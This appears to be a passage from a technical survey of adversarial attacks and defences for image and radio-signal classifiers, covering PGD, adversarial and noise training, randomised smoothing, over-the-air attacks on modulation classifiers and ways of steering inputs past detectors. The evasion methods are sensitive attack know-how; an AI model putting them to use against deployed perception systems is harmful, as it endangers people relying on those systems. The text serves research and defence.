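xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any number more than ε from its original value back to that limit. The attack usually starts from a random point within the limit. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at many different points, but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They had experimental evidence but no proof, and acknowledged that isolated perturbations with much higher loss could exist.

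### Adversarial training

The most successful defence is to train the model on adversarial examples made against it during training. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. In practice, the software runs PGD on each batch of pictures and then adjusts the parameters to classify the altered pictures correctly. With seven attack steps, as in their CIFAR-10 experiments, each adjustment takes roughly eight gradient calculations where ordinary training takes one.

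Their larger CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of test pictures correctly after ordinary training. After adversarial training with changes of up to 8/255, it classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 45.8% of pictures altered by a 20-step PGD attack. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned nothing useful and gave every picture the same class, even though they learned successfully with ordinary training.

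These are white-box results. For an attacker who has to use a substitute network, the choice of substitute matters a lot. Perturbations computed on an ordinarily trained copy left the defended network with 86.0% accuracy, almost as high as on unaltered pictures, while those computed on a second adversarially trained copy reduced it to 64.2%.

The attack used in training also matters. Goodfellow and colleagues trained with their one-step method, and the error rate on MNIST under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that when ε is large, a network trained this way can learn to recognise the narrow set of perturbations the method produces, and that such networks had no resistance to PGD. The 17.9% error rate is therefore probably due as much to the weakness of the attack as to the strength of the model.

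### Why resistance to noise falls short

Training on random noise is simpler than training on attacks, but it gave little protection when Goodfellow and colleagues tested it as a control. They trained the same type of network on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and the one-step attack still produced an error rate of 86.2%. With noise spread evenly between −ε and ε, the error rate was 90.4%, no better than with no defence. On average, random noise has no component along any given direction, so training on it rarely includes perturbations in the direction an attacker would choose.

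Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, showed how closely the two kinds of error are nevertheless related. Take a picture x that a linear model classifies correctly, and let d be the distance from x to the model's decision boundary, beyond which every point is an error. Now add Gaussian noise, meaning an independent, normally distributed value with standard deviation σ for each of the n numbers. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and this part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, whatever n is. The error rate μ is the probability that it exceeds d:

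μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The noise as a whole is much longer than this one part. It has n independent components, so its typical length is σ√n.

Ford and colleagues give an example with σ = 0.1, an error rate of 1% and pictures the size of those in CIFAR-10. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, from the original picture. A typical noisy picture is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54, away. The model classifies 99% of these noisy pictures correctly, yet its nearest error is more than twenty times closer. If the perturbation that reaches this error is spread equally over all 3,072 numbers, it changes each by about 0.004, which is one step in an ordinary image file. The noise changes them by a root-mean-square average of about 25 steps.

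By the same formula, the distance increases slowly as noise resistance improves. Doubling it from 0.23 to 0.47 at the same σ would require the error rate in noise to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. A test on a few thousand noisy pictures could not distinguish a model with that error rate from a perfect one.

Ford and colleagues tested the linear prediction on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test picture, they measured the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network differed most, with its nearest errors further away than predicted.

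The prediction is less exact for individual pictures. With noise of σ = 0.08 added to one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the network classified it as "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. When any wrong class counted as an error, PGD found one at only 0.024.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality sets a limit for every classifier, linear or not, on pictures that already contain noise. If a classifier gets a share μ of noisy copies wrong, with μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary achieves this limit. The five networks that Ford and colleagues tested were already close to it, so most further progress on noisy pictures would have to come from making fewer errors in noise, which is itself difficult. A network they trained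 on CIFAR-10 with noise of σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of its noisy training pictures correctly, but only 77.5% of new pictures with the same noise.

### What noise training and adversarial training improve

Noise is only one of the ordinary disturbances that affect camera images. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet test images at five levels of severity. The corruptions include snow, frost, fog, compression, changes in brightness and contrast, and several kinds of noise and blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich also made a smaller version, CIFAR-10-C, for CIFAR-10. These benchmarks measure average accuracy under corruptions not tailored to the model, whereas adversarial robustness is accuracy under the worst perturbation within a limit.

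Ford and colleagues used both kinds of test to compare ordinary, noise-trained and adversarially trained networks. Noise training moderately improved robustness to adversarial perturbations, and adversarial training improved it more. Their CIFAR-10-C results show accuracy under ordinary corruptions, in per cent. The first three columns of figures are averages over the five severity levels, and the last two are for the most severe level only.

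| Training | All corruptions | Shot noise | Glass blur | Severe fog | Severe contrast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 76.3 | 59.3 | 51.1 | 76.6 | 85.7 |
| with noise, σ up to 0.1 | 81.2 | 91.8 | 79.6 | 38.0 | 19.4 |
| adversarial | 80.9 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 44.2 | 55.3 |

Both methods helped greatly with noise and some kinds of blur, but made the network much worse in severe fog and at very low contrast. This may be because a network trained to ignore small differences between pixels also ignores those that remain in a washed-out picture, though Ford and colleagues left the question open. A defence against tiny chosen perturbations could therefore make a car's camera system less reliable in fog. Training with more noise, with σ up to 0.4, reduced average accuracy to 74.7%, below that of the ordinary network.

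MNIST was an exception to the link between the two kinds of robustness. The adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues resists small perturbations well, but under Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. When random pixels turned black, its accuracy fell to 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network. The adversarially trained network appears to have learned to threshold each pixel. On nearly black-and-white digits, this removes any change too small to cross the threshold, which is very effective when the perturbation of each pixel is strictly limited, but Gaussian noise has no such limit. The threshold also makes the model strongly non-linear, so the distance formula no longer applies.

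Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found that adversarial training reduced overall accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images. On the ImageNet-C benchmark, the accuracy of a standard 50-layer network fell from 39.2% to 29.1%, and that of a 152-layer network from 45.0% to 35.0%. Fog and contrast were again among the worst cases. These results contradict the idea that robustness to chosen perturbations and robustness to ordinary corruptions generally improve together.

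Part of the decline comes from adversarial training itself. The adversarially trained 50-layer network was already about 15 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network on unaltered pictures, so it lost slightly fewer points to the corruptions. But a user needs the correct answer in fog whatever the cause of the error. Hendrycks and Dietterich give an opposite example, a defence called adversarial logit pairing, which made a network more robust to common perturbations even though other researchers had already bypassed it as a protection against adversarial examples.

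Noise training did better in the experiments of Rusak and colleagues. They tuned the noise level and left half of each training batch unaltered, which raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 49.4%. Noise is itself part of that benchmark, but accuracy on the other corruptions rose as well, from 42.3% to 47.1%. Their attacks on the same networks show how far noise training carries over:

| Training | Unaltered | Attack with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 0.12 | Attack with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.001 |
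|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 75.2% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| with noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.3% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| adversarial | 60.5% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

Noise training gave some protection without reducing accuracy on unaltered pictures. But the noise-trained network still misclassified more than 70% of the pictures under the attack in the last column, which changes each pixel value by at most a quarter of the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. Adversarial training protected the network almost completely against changes this small, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about 15 percentage points.

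Another idea from noise reduction is to clean the picture before classifying it. Researchers have proposed JPEG compression, coarser brightness steps, smoothing and random resizing as defences against adversarial examples. Several of these seemed to work because they made the gradient useless to the attacker, so PGD failed to find errors that were still there. Attacks designed for these defences then found the errors. Ford and colleagues tested several of the broken defences on ordinary Gaussian noise and found that none helped there either. They suggest this test as a quick way to expose a false defence, since measuring accuracy in noise is much easier than finding the worst perturbation. The test is not conclusive, because the MNIST network would fail it despite its real resistance to small perturbations.

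### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is the clearest case of a noise method that carries over from random noise to chosen perturbations. It adds noise to images both in training and when classifying them. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the strongest guarantee the method can give.

The designer first trains an ordinary classifier f on pictures with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. To classify a new picture x, the system makes many copies, adds fresh noise to each, and runs f on all of them. The class with the most votes is the output of the smoothed classifier g:

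g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + noise) = c) is largest.

Let p_A be the probability of the winning class and p_B that of the runner-up. Then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the output. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, this gives R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. An attacker could use a perturbation of length 1 to change one number in the picture by the full 255 steps, 100 numbers by 25 steps each, or 1,000 numbers by 8.

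The proof depends on how far the noisy copies overlap. Adding a perturbation δ to the picture shifts the whole cloud of copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely coincide, so f must give most copies the same class as before. The attacker gains most if f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. In a two-class problem, the winner's share of the vote can then fall from p_A to

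Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

but no further. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 can reduce the winner's share from 99% to about 91%. Only at a length of 1.16 could the share reach one half and the output change.

With two classes, R equals −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the formula of Ford and colleagues, where μ is the error rate in noise. For σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, R is again 0.23. A linear model certainly has an error at that distance, and because the linear model is the worst case, the smoothed classifier can have no error any closer. A single run of f has no such guarantee and could have an error much closer to the picture. The vote removes that error, provided that f answers correctly on most noisy copies.

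Because the guarantee requires nothing else of f, it works for large networks. Cohen and colleagues applied it to ImageNet, choosing the best noise level for each radius:

| Guaranteed radius | Correct with guarantee | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows a larger radius but also hides more of the picture, so accuracy falls. Calculating the radius also takes a lot of computation, because nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network and the system has to estimate it from the votes. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture to keep the chance of a false guarantee below 0.1%, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture on their graphics processor. A prediction without a calculated radius needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. If the vote is too close, the system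 gives no answer, and an attacker can provoke this with a perturbation slightly shorter than R. The attack then resembles jamming, because the system loses the information but detects the loss.

The guarantee also partly solves a problem with limits on distortion, which is that the defender never sees the clean picture. The system can calculate R for the altered picture it receives. If the attacker's perturbation is shorter than R, the clean picture lies within that radius and must get the same class. But the defender still has to assume a limit on the perturbation's length, and can't check that assumption from the picture.

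Many ordinary changes to a picture are larger than any radius in the table. Covering a black area of 50 × 50 pixels with a white patch changes 7,500 numbers by 1 each, a Euclidean length of about 87. The guarantee therefore does not cover large patches, including the printed and projected patterns that attackers place in a camera's view. It also does not cover a new object placed in the scene, or a slight rotation, which shifts every edge and so changes many pixels a lot even though the scene looks the same. Cohen and colleagues proved that, without further knowledge of f, the guarantee cannot extend to perturbations longer than R. The guarantee is also only that the class stays the same, so if the classifier mistakes a clean picture of a stop sign for something else, the guarantee can apply to that wrong class.

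Adversarial training also protects mainly against the perturbations used in training. Rusak and colleagues cite experiments in which robustness to small changes to individual pixels did not extend to rotations and shifts of the image.

### Robustness records in 2026

RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, is the usual source for the best results. It tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes as a popular benchmark. Two of the attacks are improved versions of PGD, one searches for the nearest decision boundary, and one uses random search without gradients. This variety makes it harder for a defence to score well merely by hiding its gradient. Because AutoAttack is not designed for any particular defence, an adaptive attack could still reduce the scores further.

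Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The most robust model for each test, in per cent, was:

| Test | Unaltered pictures | Under AutoAttack | Best ordinary classifier, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.28 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-10, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 0.5 | 95.51 | 87.28 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255 | 75.13 | 44.78 | 96.08 |
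| ImageNet, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255 | 78.80 | 62.12 | 91.00 |

CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. All four models come from the same 2024 work by Amini and colleagues. RobustBench contained no model newer than 2024 when Bunzel examined it in July 2026, so the ranking may miss recent progress that nobody has submitted. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different CIFAR-10 model first, one by Bartoldson and colleagues that has the same network architecture as the leader in Bunzel's comparison.

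On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy has risen from 45.8% under the PGD attack in 2017 to 75.28% under AutoAttack, which is a harder test. An attacker limited to changes that people barely notice can still make the best models fail on about a quarter of CIFAR-10 pictures and well over a third of ImageNet pictures. Accuracy on unaltered pictures has recovered somewhat, but the best robust ImageNet model still trails the best ordinary one by 12.2 points. Some of this gap comes from differences in architecture, since Bunzel found an average gap of 8.5 points between robust and ordinary ImageNet models with the same architecture.

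These empirical figures show what a particular set of attacks failed to break. The certified accuracies from Cohen and colleagues are guarantees, but they date from 2019 and should count as a minimum for what is possible now. They also measure perturbations differently, by Euclidean length. A perturbation that changes every number in an ImageNet picture by 4/255 has a Euclidean length of about 6.1, twice the largest radius in their table. A certificate for that largest radius would not cover most of the perturbations in RobustBench's ImageNet test.

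A classifier's accuracy under attack depends on how large a change the attacker is allowed to make. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small network trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy under AutoAttack of 46.95% with changes of up to 8/255, 22.29% with 16/255, and 11.48% with 32/255. The last figure is barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

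## Radio signal classifiers under jamming and under adversarial signals

Researchers can compare jamming and deception more directly on a radio receiver than on an image classifier, because both attacks reach the receiver as radio signals and can be set to the same power. The learned perception system here is a modulation classifier, which takes a short stretch of received signal and outputs the modulation, the method the transmitter used to encode its bits.

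### Modulation classification

A transmitter encodes bits by changing the phase, amplitude or frequency of a radio wave. The BPSK scheme switches between two opposite phases, so each symbol carries one bit. QPSK uses four phases to carry two bits, and QAM16 uses sixteen combinations of phase and amplitude to carry four. The receiver describes the wave at each moment by two numbers, I and Q, the strengths of its cosine and sine parts. On a plot of I against Q, the symbols of a clean BPSK signal fall on two points, those of QPSK on four, and those of QAM16 on a grid of sixteen. Noise spreads the points into clouds that can overlap.

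A radio that recognises modulation schemes can keep up with a transmitter that switches schemes without notice, or find out who is using a frequency before transmitting on it. An eavesdropper also needs to know the modulation to decode a message, so the sender has a reason to attack the eavesdropper's classifier and can do so by adding a perturbation to its own signal.

Many of the experiments use RML2016.10a, a public dataset generated with the GNU Radio software. It contains 220,000 examples of 11 modulations, at 20 signal-to-noise ratios (SNR) from −20 to 18 dB. Each example has 128 pairs of I and Q values, or 256 numbers, compared with 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image.

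Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, introduced two measures of a perturbation's strength:

PSR = perturbation power / signal power

PNR = perturbation power / noise power = PSR × SNR.

In decibels, the product becomes a sum. If the SNR is 10 dB, a perturbation with a PSR of −10 dB has a PNR of 0 dB, so it is as strong as the noise.

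In image experiments a human observer can judge whether a perturbation is noticeable, but nobody inspects a waveform by eye, so radio experiments use the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) instead. Sadeghi and Larsson count a perturbation as nearly imperceptible if its PNR is 0 dB or less. This standard is lenient to the attacker, because at 0 dB the perturbation doubles the unwanted power, and a receiver that has measured its own noise level could detect the increase. At −10 dB the perturbation raises the unwanted power by only a tenth.

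### Chosen perturbations and jamming at equal power

Sadeghi and Larsson attacked VT-CNN2, a small neural network from 2016. For each wrong class, their algorithm computes the gradient towards that class and searches for the shortest step along it that changes the output. It then picks the class that needs the least power. At all three SNRs they tested, perturbations about as strong as the noise made the network misclassify every example. Perturbations ten or more times weaker still reduced its accuracy considerably.

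Unlike a jammer, this attacker knows the network and the exact signal, and lines up the perturbation with the signal sample by sample. For a fairer comparison, Sadeghi and Larsson built a universal perturbation, a single fixed signal added to every example. They computed the direction of attack for each example in a random set, then took the first principal component of these directions, which is roughly what they had most in common. At a PSR of −10 dB, this signal halved the network's accuracy, while Gaussian noise of the same power did far less damage.

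The fixed signal worked almost as well after a random shift in time, so the attacker doesn't have to synchronise with the transmitter. The shift probably matters little because the examples start at arbitrary points in a transmission, so the network has to respond to patterns wherever they occur. A universal perturbation computed on a substitute network of a different design was about as effective. Sadeghi and Larsson call this a black-box attack, but the attacker had the training data but not the model, which is closer to a grey-box attack in NIST's taxonomy.

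The √n argument from the image experiments gives a rough estimate of the attacker's expected advantage over noise. For n = 256, the factor is 16 in amplitude, so noise would need 256 times the power, or 24 dB more, to have the same effect.

The measured advantage is smaller than the linear estimate. In *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019) used the fast gradient sign method on a similar network. At a PSR of −10 dB, the perturbation pushed accuracy below the one in eleven expected from random guessing. Gaussian noise needed 8 dB more, about six times the power, to do the same. The linear estimate applies only to small changes, but noise that strong has almost two thirds of the signal's power and destroys much of the information in the signal. A one-step attack also doesn't show the most an attacker could achieve.

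Flowers and colleagues also varied the input length, using a second simulated dataset with five modulations. They compared networks with windows of 128, 256 and 512 samples. On clean signals, networks with longer windows were more accurate. The order reversed once the perturbation exceeded about 3% of the signal's power. A longer window helps against noise because random errors average out, but it also gives an attacker more samples to alter.

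The 100% misclassification figure needs some qualification. In *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024) attacked the same type of network on the same dataset, using a method adapted from Sadeghi and Larsson. At a PNR of 0 dB, the undefended network still correctly classified 37% of PAM4 signals and 21% of AM-DSB signals, but fewer than 2% of signals in each of the other seven modulations they list. One possible reason some signals were still classified correctly is that the attack always uses the full permitted power, and too large a change can push a signal past the region where the network misclassifies it.

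### Noise, timing and the radio channel

Sadeghi and Larsson added the perturbation directly to the classifier's input. Flowers and colleagues point out that this assumes the attacker has already broken into the receiver's signal processing, so they also simulated a sender who adds the perturbation before transmission to hide the modulation from an eavesdropper.

Noise at the eavesdropper's receiver weakened the attack for three of the four modulations tested. In one BPSK example, with a perturbation 10 dB below the signal, random noise half as strong as the perturbation restored the correct answer on average. Noise did not restore it in individual 8PSK and QAM16 examples. Moving the classifier's window by four samples also raised its accuracy by 20% under one perturbation, and a frequency error of only 0.1% of the sampling rate raised it by about 10%. The perturbations in these tests were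 specific to each signal, so Sadeghi and Larsson's finding that universal perturbations tolerate time shifts does not apply to them.

The sender also has to keep the message readable for the intended receiver. With a perturbation 8 dB below a BPSK signal, the sender needed about 2 dB more transmission power to keep the same bit error rate, and an eavesdropper with an SNR of 10 dB still identified the modulation 20% of the time. QAM16 packs its symbols more closely, and the two strongest perturbations corrupted about 16% and 25% of its bits even without noise, so they could harm the receiver more than the eavesdropper.

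An attacker with a separate transmitter faces a further problem. A radio channel, the path from transmitter to receiver, weakens a signal and rotates its phase. Suppose the perturbation that would work best at the classifier has the complex value gᵢ at sample i (I and Q written as one number), and the channel multiplies that sample by hᵢ, with size |hᵢ| and phase φᵢ. If the attacker simply sends gᵢ, the score of a linear classifier changes in proportion to

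Σ |hᵢ| |gᵢ|² cos φᵢ.

If the phases vary at random from sample to sample, the terms largely cancel, and the perturbation does little more than noise would. An attacker who knows the channel can send hᵢ*gᵢ instead, where the star reverses the phase. The sum then becomes Σ |hᵢ|² |gᵢ|², whose terms are all positive. Gaussian noise needs no such correction because it is still noise after its phase is rotated, so a jammer loses only power in the channel.

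Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) tested this on VT-CNN2 in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels*. Despite the title, they simulated the channel. At low power, Sadeghi and Larsson's attack had almost no effect when it ignored the channel, whereas the phase-corrected attack worked. Dividing by hᵢ to undo the channel worked less well, because it puts most of the power into the samples that the channel weakens most.

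*Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020), a longer paper by the same group, found that knowing the channel helped an attacker more than knowing the signal. A universal perturbation made from 40 recorded signals and exact knowledge of the channel worked better than attacks made with knowledge of the exact signal but only the typical behaviour of the channel. A perturbation made for one receiver had no effect on a second receiver with a different channel, though the attacker could design one to deceive both. The choice of substitute network also mattered more than in Sadeghi and Larsson's test. At high power, adding one hidden layer to the substitute made the attack about as weak as one designed without accounting for the channel.

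An attacker with several antennas can send each sample from whichever antenna has the best channel at that moment. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Antennas Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classifiers*, found that this made deliberately chosen perturbations much more effective, and that adding more antennas increased the effect. Random noise sent from two antennas in the same way still did little. Splitting the power among uncoordinated attackers brought no gain.

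These simulations give each of the 128 samples its own channel gain. On many real links the gain hardly changes over such a short time, so the results may overstate both how much the channel degrades an uncorrected perturbation and how much switching antennas at every sample helps. The equal-power comparison also leaves out the jammer's simplest option, transmitting more power. It does show that a chosen perturbation needs less power than noise, if the attacker can get it to the classifier in the right form.

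### Defences built for noise

The most common defence against noise is to train across many noise levels, and VT-CNN2 was trained on signals at 20 SNRs. Gaussian jamming as strong as the noise reduces an SNR of 10 dB to 7 dB, which is well within the training range. An adversarial perturbation of the same power still made the network misclassify almost everything.

Adding further noise during training helps a little. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks* reports that training on ten noisy copies of each example raised accuracy at every perturbation strength tested when the added noise was weak, but made the classifier worse when it was strong. Part of the improvement had little to do with attacks, because the network has more parameters than there are training examples and benefits from any extra data.

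The same paper tested randomised smoothing, which also adds noise when classifying, by labelling several noisy copies of a signal and taking the most common label. In one case, the attacker had altered a QAM64 signal to look like QAM16. The classifier labelled 14 of the 20 noisy copies as QAM64 and 6 as QAM16. The majority was right, but the margin was too small for 95% confidence, so the system returned no label. In another case, the classifier labelled all 20 copies correctly.

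A low-pass filter is another standard defence against noise. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*, observed that most signals in RML2016.10a concentrate their power at low frequencies, while noise and gradient-based perturbations spread over a wider band. They combined a filter with added noise, which raised accuracy by an average of 19.37% under the one-step attack and 18.21% under PGD. Training on noise alone helped only against weak perturbations. The filter's advantage in certified accuracy is less clear, because the paper's discussion of the results says plain smoothing consistently did best, but its conclusion ranks the filtered version first.

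The filter also damages some genuine signals. It removed about nine tenths of the power of AM-SSB signals, but only half the power of the perturbations added to them. An attacker who knows about the filter can restrict the perturbation to frequencies the filter passes, just as a counterfeit satellite signal has the same spectrum as the true one. Attack designers have started to consider such defences. *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) presents perturbations designed to be covert and includes a frequency filter in its experiments.

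### Defences built for attacks

Adversarial training was designed for chosen perturbations, but in the experiments of Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, like noise training, it worked against weak perturbations and lost most of its effect against strong ones. It is still a common baseline for new defences. For example, *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) compares a method for cleaning signals with a classifier fine-tuned on PGD examples, using 24 modulations at an SNR of 10 dB.

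Another approach is to reject suspect signals. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues noticed that in VT-CNN2, the difference between a clean signal and its adversarial version grows from layer to layer, while the difference caused by noise of the same power does not grow in this way. They replaced the final decision with a second classifier, which uses the outputs of the network's last layer to score each modulation and rejects the signal if no score is high enough. They set the threshold to reject 10% of the clean signals that the system would otherwise classify correctly. They also trained the network with Gaussian noise and less certain labels to make it less overconfident.

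They tested this with an adaptive attack, which had to produce both a wrong class and a score above the threshold. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for some of the modulations, counting a rejected signal as correct.

| Modulation | Undefended, PNR −10 dB | Defended, PNR −10 dB | Undefended, PNR 0 dB | Defended, PNR 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-SSB | 16.5 | 98.5 | 0.1 | 59.2 |
| QAM64 | 12.7 | 59.1 | 0.4 | 34.4 |
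| 8PSK | 1.2 | 54.4 | 0.0 | 5.9 |
| QPSK | 1.9 | 31.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| BPSK | 64.4 | 65.5 | 0.2 | 7.0 |
| PAM4 | 86.3 | 82.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 |

The defence helped greatly with some modulations when the perturbation was weak, but it largely failed for BPSK, QPSK and 8PSK once the perturbation was as strong as the noise. The attack used only one gradient step for each target class, so a stronger adaptive attack might reduce these figures further. The figures also count rejections as correct. A rejection at least saves an eavesdropper from trying to decode with the wrong scheme, but a sender who only wants to keep the message unread succeeds whether the signal is rejected or misclassified. The same system also performed well against Gaussian jamming. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues describe their data as real radio signals, although RML2016.10a is simulated. Their paper cites nothing later than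 2020, so the work seems older than its date.

A more recent defence forces the classifier to discard fine detail. *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic, 2026) converts each signal of 1,024 I/Q pairs into 64 blocks of learned features and replaces each block with one of 128 stored patterns, usually the closest. Choosing among 128 patterns takes 7 bits, so the final layers receive only 448 bits (64 × 7) instead of the original 65,536. A small perturbation often leaves the choice of patterns unchanged, and then it has no effect on the output. The method should also help against weak noise for the same reason, although its designers intended it for attacks.

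Under a white-box PGD attack that changed each number by at most 0.1, the quantised classifier kept about 90% accuracy, while the ordinary one fell to about 33%. On clean signals, the quantised classifier was slightly less accurate, at 99.47% compared with 100%. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic also tried quantisation as a separate cleaning step before an ordinary classifier, which then had more than 95% accuracy under weak and medium perturbations. With a similar cleaning step that did not use quantisation, accuracy was only 54% under the PGD attack with the same 0.1 limit.

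These results look much better than the earlier ones, but the task was easier. It had six types of signal instead of eleven, all simulated and with little noise. The reported results also come from attacks that use gradients, which are hard to compute through the defence because choosing among stored patterns is not a smooth operation. Several image defences seemed strong for this reason until researchers designed attacks to get around them. Search methods that need no gradient, or an attack that replaces the choice of patterns with a smooth approximation, would be a harder test.

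Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic deliberately leave out transmission through the air. Their attacker alters signals that a mobile network has already received and is storing or passing between components from different suppliers, so it is reasonable to assume direct access to the classifier's input. For an attacker with a distant transmitter, the results from Flowers and colleagues and from Kim and colleagues come from simulated channels, and success on a real link could be lower or higher. Real links also differ from the training data even without an attack, so *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) combines a defence against adversarial signals with adaptation to new signal conditions.

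## Detectors that try to screen out adversarial inputs

Making a model classify altered inputs correctly is hard, so many researchers have tried to recognise and reject them instead, which seems easier. One example is the radio classifier that rejects signals that don't fit any modulation well. In such a detector, the plausibility check C is a statistical test or a trained model, and an attacker has to get past both C and the classifier f. Most published tests of these detectors use image classifiers, often on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

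### Detector designs

The most direct design adds a second classifier. The designer runs a known attack on the training pictures, labels the originals "natural" and the altered versions "adversarial", and trains a network to tell them apart. This network can work from the picture itself or from the values in the inner layers of the original classifier. In a variant, the designer gives the original classifier one extra class for adversarial pictures.

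Another design measures how close an input lies to the training data. Pixels are a poor basis for this, since two photographs of the same dog can differ at every pixel. The detector therefore works in feature space, using the outputs h(x) of the network's last hidden layer, where pictures with similar content tend to lie close together. If the network assigns picture x to class t, the detector computes the density

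K(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) Σ exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²),

where the sum runs over the training pictures s in Xₜ, the set for class t, and σ sets how quickly a picture's contribution fades with distance. The detector rejects x if K(x) is below a threshold. The idea is that an altered dog labelled "cat" should have features unlike those of real cats.

A detector can also compress or blur the picture and check whether the model's answer changes. The model should still recognise a real cat after slight blurring, but a delicate perturbation may no longer work. Another option is to disturb the network itself by leaving on dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network, after training ends. The system runs the network about 30 times on the same picture and rejects the picture if the answers vary too much.

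Each design needs a threshold, and setting it to miss fewer attacks causes more false alarms. False alarms matter a lot for a perception system. If a car's camera delivers 30 frames per second and the detector rejects 1% of genuine frames, it rejects a genuine frame about every three seconds.

### Steering an input back into the accepted region

These detectors can work well on corrupted or unfamiliar inputs. Dirt on a lens, for example, changes a picture in ways unrelated to how the detector works, and the detector rejects many pictures changed in this way. An attacker who knows the detector can search for a change that it will accept.

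Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, set up this search as a minimisation problem. Their attacks differ from detector to detector, but the general form is

minimise ‖x' − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x') + w · d(x').

The first term keeps the altered picture x' close to the original x. The second is the classifier's loss for the answer the attacker wants. Carlini and Wagner measure this loss by how far the score of the wanted class falls short of the highest other score, so it reaches zero once the wanted class matches that score. The term d(x') is the penalty for being flagged, which is zero if the detector accepts x' and grows as x' moves further past the threshold. The weights c and w set how much each goal counts, and the attacker can adjust them until the attack succeeds.

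An example with two numbers shows what the penalty does. Suppose an input consists of a and b, and the classifier answers "stop sign" if a + b is below 2 and "speed limit" otherwise. In genuine inputs b rarely leaves the range from −0.5 to 0.5, so the detector rejects anything outside it. The attacker starts from a stop sign at (0, 0), sets c to 4 and minimises

a² + b² + 4 · max(0, 2 − a − b) + w · max(0, |b| − 0.5).

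| Weight w | Best input (a, b) | Distance from original | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 1.41 | rejects |
| 1 | (1.25, 0.75) | 1.46 | rejects |
| 2 or more | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.58 | accepts |

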